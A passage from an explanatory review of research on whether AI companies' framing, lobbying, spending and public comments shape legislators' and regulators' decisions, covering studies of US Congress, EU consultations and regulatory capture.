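An experiment can show that a message changes opinion without showing that legislators notice. To study whether they do, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used lists of keywords to sort them into an innovation frame, an ethics frame and a competition frame, which is the same as the race frame. He then estimated whether Congress tweeted more about a subject in the weeks when the public did.

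| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets a week from Congress | Rise above normal | Chance of a gap this large if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

The figures show what followed a rise of one standard deviation in the public's tweets. A similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4 percent more tweets from the public. A second model, in which the public, Congress and the newspaper could influence one another with a delay, gave similar results.

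Schiff concludes that Congress follows the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics. The ethics finding is less secure because Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so the test could easily have missed a real influence. Schiff allows that there may have been some. The public's estimated influence on Congress's tweets about competition is close to zero, yet the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in those three years. Members must have picked up the race frame from somewhere else, perhaps from military experts, news about China or companies. Schiff had no separate data on companies, so his study can't settle the question.

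He also warns that the results do not prove causation. An outside event may have prompted both groups to talk. People who use the hashtag #AI are not a representative sample of voters, and a member who tweets about innovation may support or oppose a given rule. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release.

### One message and a long campaign

Survey experiments may overstate the effect of a company's argument, or miss the added effect of repetition and spending. Participants are shown a message and answer questions a minute later. Voters in a campaign can ignore an advertisement, hear it many times, or forget it by polling day, and they know or can find out who is behind it.

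The largest omission from these experiments is the other side's reply. Kuo and Gallego's last group read two opposing claims, but each was a single sentence and neither answered the other. In Brussels, the researchers whose figures were the basis for the €31 billion estimate publicly explained what was wrong with it. No experiment on AI rules has tested whether a cost argument still persuades people after a rebuttal like that. In experiments on other subjects, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that people who heard opposing messages weeks apart mostly sided with the latest one. If that holds for AI, a company with enough money to speak last has an advantage that no single survey would reveal.

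Spending can also have effects its sponsors did not want. Axios observed in June 2026 that the industry's political money had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Any advertising may therefore hurt a company that benefits from public indifference. An observer told Michigan Public that the contest between rival AI groups was "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway races, though it was not a scientific one because nobody assigned the money at random.

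Events during a campaign can also change how persuasive an argument is. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on messages in favour of regulation. In the first round, participants treated warnings about future AI disasters as conjecture. Then the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became known, and the researchers replaced their references to Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of it. In the second round, many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified and found the warnings persuasive. Focus groups are small and have no control group, and dropping the three famous names may also have helped. But an experiment that ended before the incident became known would have tested only the weaker version of the warning.

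## Studies of lobbying success and of regulators' decisions

Experiments can control who hears an argument but can't reproduce a years-long lobbying campaign that meets organised opposition. Political scientists study such campaigns by following real issues and draft rules. They have found that lobbyists seldom change the terms of a debate already under way, and that regulators often acknowledge comments without acting on them.

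### How often lobbyists reframe an issue

Most accounts of lobbying cover famous fights, which make lobbyists look more effective than they usually are. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose issues at random. They sampled the reports that lobbying organisations must file with the US Congress, with the busiest organisations most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each selected organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to a dispute over the legal definitions of "boat" and "ship". They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues for about four years.

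The same team tested the common belief that clever advocates win by reframing an issue (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues 2007, *Washington*). They asked lobbyists for their main argument, then called back one person per issue 18 to 24 months later to ask whether it had changed. They also checked press coverage. They counted a reframing as complete if a new argument had come to dominate the debate, and as partial if it had joined the older arguments without replacing them.

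Only four of the 98 issues met either definition, three of them partially. In one of the partial cases, the Clinton administration had banned new roads in national forests, and officials under George W. Bush added an argument for local control to the old dispute between environmentalists and the timber industry. The single complete reframing concerned a telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but the economy weakened and legislators began to talk about the $5 billion a year it raised, a change the companies had not planned.

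Berry and colleagues think the main obstacle to reframing is the other side, which watches for new arguments and answers them. Allies also have to agree on a message, and a lobbyist who returns to the same office every few months with a different story loses credibility. Policy changed on 30 percent of the issues within two years and on 40 percent within four, but the changes seemed unrelated to reframing. Only four issues were reframed, though, so the study could hardly have detected a connection.

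The team could not see how issues were first framed, because most were already well advanced when the interviews began. Techdirt described the first of the bills that led to SOPA as censorship on the day the bill made news, so a study that began a year later would have recorded a stable frame. Two years is also too short to catch a slow change. Opponents of encryption rules took two decades to move from arguing about lost exports to arguing about security. The findings are evidence against the idea that a company can reverse an ongoing dispute with a new slogan, but they don't show how much a company gains by being the first to describe a law.

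### Money and the status quo

Money predicted success no better than new arguments did. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, gathered data on more than 1,200 organisations active on the 98 issues. Businesses and professional groups had much more money than citizen groups, but rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side.

Money does not guarantee that lobbying succeeds. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish the telephone tax and hired a former White House counsel, and nobody organised against them. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had gone. For decades, banks have fought credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, and have usually lost. A banking lobbyist complained that the public associated credit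 unions with the small-town lender in *It's a Wonderful Life*. Credit unions also have a federal regulator whose main purpose is to keep them healthy.

Leech and colleagues explain the general result by noting that the two sides of an issue tend to have similar resources, because poor citizen groups often work with rich companies that want the same thing. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this with research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten industries on more than 2,000 poll questions. Those positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did.

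Both findings can be true. When one group of companies defeats another, the winner may not be the richer side, but the outcome is still one that some companies wanted and the public may not have. Money can also keep an issue from coming up. Baumgartner and colleagues included neglected issues in their sample, but only if at least one organisation was lobbying on them.

AI policy disputes have recently begun to resemble the evenly matched ones. Supporters of regulation now have their own campaign network, which outspent Leading the Future in the Manhattan primary and still lost. In earlier fights, such as the one over the Kids Online Safety Act, the companies' main opponents were parents and campaigners with far less money. The finding about money therefore applies better to AI in 2026 than to social media in 2024.

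A side's chances depended much more on whether it was defending existing policy, which was among the best single predictors of success. Policy stayed the same on 60 percent of the issues for four years, so a lobbyist who opposed every change would have won about that often without persuading anyone. A review of the book in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010) adds that when policy did change, the change was usually large.

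The advantage of existing policy explains the outcome of several American technology disputes better than the arguments do. Opponents of SB 1047 and supporters of federal preemption made much the same arguments about innovation and China, but SB 1047 was defeated and preemption failed twice in Congress. Defenders of the status quo don't always win, though, as FOSTA and California's SB 53 both passed.

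The 98 issues date from before Facebook, and lobbying may have changed since then. Twenty years after the original research ended, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have returned to these issues to study whether business has gained influence relative to citizen groups.

### One company's frame and a whole camp's

In Europe, frames seem to be linked to lobbying success, but only when many organisations on the same side of an issue use the same one, whether or not they work together. For *Framing by the Flock* (2019), Junk and Rasmussen studied 50 policy issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They coded newspaper articles to see whether more than 600 companies, unions and campaign groups argued from safety, the economy, the environment or rights, then checked which of them got the policy they wanted.

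What an organisation stressed had no significant effect on its success, but what its camp stressed did. Its predicted chance of success was 26 percent in the least united camp and 65 percent in the most united camp. The chance was 63 percent when the camp's main frame dominated the whole debate and 41 percent when a different frame did.

These differences are large, but the first compares the two extremes in the data, and most camps fall in between. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A camp with one obviously good argument will probably repeat it and also win, and newspapers may give more space to a frame that ministers have already adopted. The data also omit arguments made only in private meetings. Still, the result is more consistent with the encryption dispute of the 1990s, when software firms, their trade association and friendly members of Congress all warned of lost sales, than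 with the image of one company with a brilliant message.

AI companies are no longer united on regulation. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption of state laws, and Anthropic paid for a campaign against it. Each side may still be as united as before, but the opponents of preemption now include a company that knows how the technology works, which makes it harder to present state laws as the work of people who don't.

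The split also makes it harder for one frame to dominate. Junk and Egerod compare lobbying to a tug of war, in which one camp's success reduces the other's. If Anthropic's money and arguments keep the "patchwork" complaint from dominating the debate, the gap between 63 and 41 percent roughly indicates how much its former allies could lose. But those figures come from other issues in other countries. The race frame also may not fit the model, because Anthropic uses it too, and when both camps use a frame, its dominance is little help in predicting who will win.

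The Senate's vote to delete the ban on state AI laws fits poorly with the finding about unity, because the ban's supporters kept mostly to two arguments while the winners used several. One vote can't refute a pattern across 50 issues. The winners were again defending existing law, which may have mattered more than having one message.

### Comments on draft rules

A US agency that proposes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and it leaves a written record, so researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule. Legislators, by contrast, do not have to explain their votes.

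Early studies, from 1998 and 2002, found little sign that business had more influence than other groups, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found a good deal of evidence that it did. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee, examined about 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that final rules tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for, and found no similar movement towards other groups. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, reviews this research and concludes that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

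This is an association, and part of it has innocent explanations. Businesses know what a rule will cost them and can point out errors that others might miss. An agency may also publish a strict draft that it expects to relax. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analyses 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and finds that when an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups, so a company could easily overestimate its influence if it judged by citations. Love attributes the pattern to legal risk. An agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court, so it answers the objection and keeps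 its policy.

The remaining third doesn't measure influence either, since the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. Some influence also doesn't show up as changes to the text. A company that writes to defend a draft it likes will look as if it failed when the agency changes nothing, even though that is what the company wanted.

Neither Love nor the Yackees separated how a comment was framed from what it contained. The closest evidence is a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If their answers are accurate, a warning about lost innovation should have more influence when it includes figures. However, the officials may remember evidence as having influenced them more than it did.

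In the EU, a comment's success seems to depend on who sends it as well as what it contains. Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, studied 482 technical regulations that the European Commission adopted between 2015 and 2023 without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. The Commission publishes a draft, accepts comments for four weeks and then issues the final text. Logeart collected all 129,153 comments, about 93 percent of them from citizens. To identify successful comments, she used software that detects copied wording and, separately, a language model that compared each request with the changes to the draft.

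She then matched similar comments on the same regulation from organisations that had and had not met senior Commission officials. Comments from organisations that had met these officials were 25 percent more likely to succeed. If 20 of every 100 comments succeeded without such meetings, 25 would succeed with them. Meetings with the Commission's president or the heads of its departments accounted for most of the effect.

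Organisations with access might write better comments or know the procedure better. Logeart tested this using the change of Commission in December 2019, when some organisations lost their contacts but kept their knowledge. The results pointed towards personal connections, though she calls this evidence suggestive. Officials may also choose to meet organisations whose ideas they already like, and matching comments cannot rule this out. Google used both channels, with more than 250 meetings over the period as well as written comments.

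### What companies submit about AI

Critics of the AI industry often fear information capture, in which companies send regulators so much technical material that only the companies can make sense of it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments on AI sent to American agencies.

The researchers found 40 relevant dockets, the public files in which agencies collect comments, at ten agencies. The dockets held 13,698 comments, and 2,664 were left after the researchers removed mass-produced letters, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. The researchers checked its extractions against comments they had labelled by hand, and about four in five were correct. The table gives the number of sources cited in a comment of typical length.

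| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Campaign and other civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals, and most of those sources were websites. Tran and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They concluded that little supports the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

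Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Companies that belong to an association may leave the formal argument to it and use their own letters to describe their products and make political points. Counting businesses and trade associations together would narrow the gap between industry and everyone else.

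Citations are also an imperfect measure of evidence. A developer that reports its own model's test results may give an agency information that nobody else has, without citing anything. A campaign group can cite nine sources that all support its opinion. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups draw on many kinds of source. But the study did not record which policies the comments supported, so Tran and colleagues can't know whether the sources gave agencies more policy options to consider.

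Businesses did not cite their own work more than others did. The researchers had expected them to, as food companies had in consultations on public health. About 56 percent of the commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for over half of all such citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. But 64 percent of the papers of their own that businesses cited had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities. That figure covers only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research.

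These findings don't show what the agencies did with the comments. Many of the dockets were requests for information that have not led to a rule, so they had no outcome to test. The study weakens one explanation of how companies might influence AI rules, but it has no bearing on meetings, testimony or campaign money.

### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which companies might capture AI regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, funding research and running public campaigns. They then looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

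The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 collected in a private forum where they had been sharing news about corporate influence. For the other 75, they searched Google News for stories about AI policy around three international AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. They kept only stories from Reuters, which an earlier study had rated the most reliable source, filtered the headlines for words such as "openai" and "antitrust", discarded irrelevant stories and sampled from the 181 that remained.

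The choice of articles strongly affects the results. All 25 forum articles contained a capture mechanism, but the researchers had collected them because they were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The total of 249 therefore describes only this collection. It can't be used to estimate how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues do not use it that way.

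Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. In one case, a coder had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussions make the definitions clearer, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could get a different count from the same articles.

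Nearly half the articles, 49, also contained an argument used to justify a mechanism. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Next came warnings about falling behind other countries, then competitiveness, which appeared in 12, and the claim that rules were unclear or inconsistent, which appeared in 7. The argument that regulation limits freedom, which includes the censorship frame, was rare. The innovation frame was more common in the forum articles (24 percent) than in the Reuters ones (13 percent).

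Birhane and colleagues write that their results do not show whether the mechanisms correlate with regulatory outcomes or cause them. The paper's title goes further than its data, because most of the 27 mechanisms are things companies do in the hope of achieving capture. A company that lobbied openly against a law and lost would still add to the count. One label, for repeating the industry's framing, does describe what governments do. It appeared alongside the competitiveness argument in eight articles, but news reports seldom show who persuaded whom.

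Interviews can get closer to that, though they collect only opinions about influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on AI policy how industry might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Many worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. If the experts are right about agenda-setting, studies that compare a draft rule with the final one begin too late to measure the most important effect, just as Berry and colleagues began too late to observe how issues were first framed.

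Companies also adapt their arguments to the stage a law has reached. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) analyses every document that lobbyists submitted in two consultations on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The documents came from a freedom of information request, and software grouped them by subject according to which words tended to occur together. In the early consultation, firms concentrated on what the law should include or leave out. In the later one, they engaged with the more specific interests of other groups.

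This is consistent with the finding that reframing is rare, because a company can move from arguing about a law's scope to arguing about its details while insisting throughout that the law will hurt innovation. But a firm that loses the argument over scope and then wins a small exemption will look successful to a researcher who reads only the second set of documents. The researchers did not measure whether either set of arguments changed the GDPR.

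### What a decisive study would need

To determine whether framing changes rules, a study would need to record what officials intended before a company spoke to them, what the company asked for and what arguments it made, and what the officials then decided. Logeart's data come closest, with drafts, comments, meetings and final texts for hundreds of regulations, but they contain no information on framing.

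The next step would be to compare the reasons organisations give for the same request. In many consultations, several organisations ask for the same change for different reasons. One firm might want a later deadline because small companies can't afford to comply, and another because Chinese rivals face no such rule. If the Commission granted requests framed in one way more often, from organisations with similar access and equally good evidence, that would be a real sign that the frame mattered. Some doubt would remain, because companies choose the frame they expect to work. For example, a firm that knows an official is worried about China will mention China, but the official might have granted the request anyway.

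Only random assignment can remove that doubt. A trade association that comments on hundreds of routine rules could write two truthful versions of each request, with the same demand and data but different reasons, and toss a coin to decide which to send. Suppose that agencies grant 10 percent of requests in one frame and 12.5 percent in the other, a relative gain as large as the one Logeart found for access. The association would have to send about 2,500 requests in each version to have a good chance of detecting that difference. AI rules alone would not be enough, since businesses sent only 709 of the substantive comments in Tran and colleagues' 40 AI dockets.

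Junk and Rasmussen's finding makes such an experiment harder. If a frame works only when a whole camp uses it, researchers will learn little from choosing one association's frame at random, because its allies will keep making their usual arguments. The researchers would have to persuade every organisation on one side of an issue to use the same randomly chosen frame, for hundreds of issues, and no industry would agree to that on a law it cared about.

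For major laws, it would be more realistic to keep a better record inside government. Before opening a consultation, officials could write down the final text they expected, the points they were unsure of and their reasons, then seal the document until the law passed. Researchers could compare it with later drafts, meeting notes and internal messages, giving them the dated starting point that process tracing usually lacks. The record would also have to show whether the officials already knew the facts, so that researchers could separate the effect of the frame from that of the information that came with it.

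Governments have little reason to volunteer such records, and companies have even less reason to supply theirs. Google's plan for the Digital Services Act became public only through a leak. Officials could also write the sealed document with its future readers in mind, so researchers would also need the officials' ordinary working papers.
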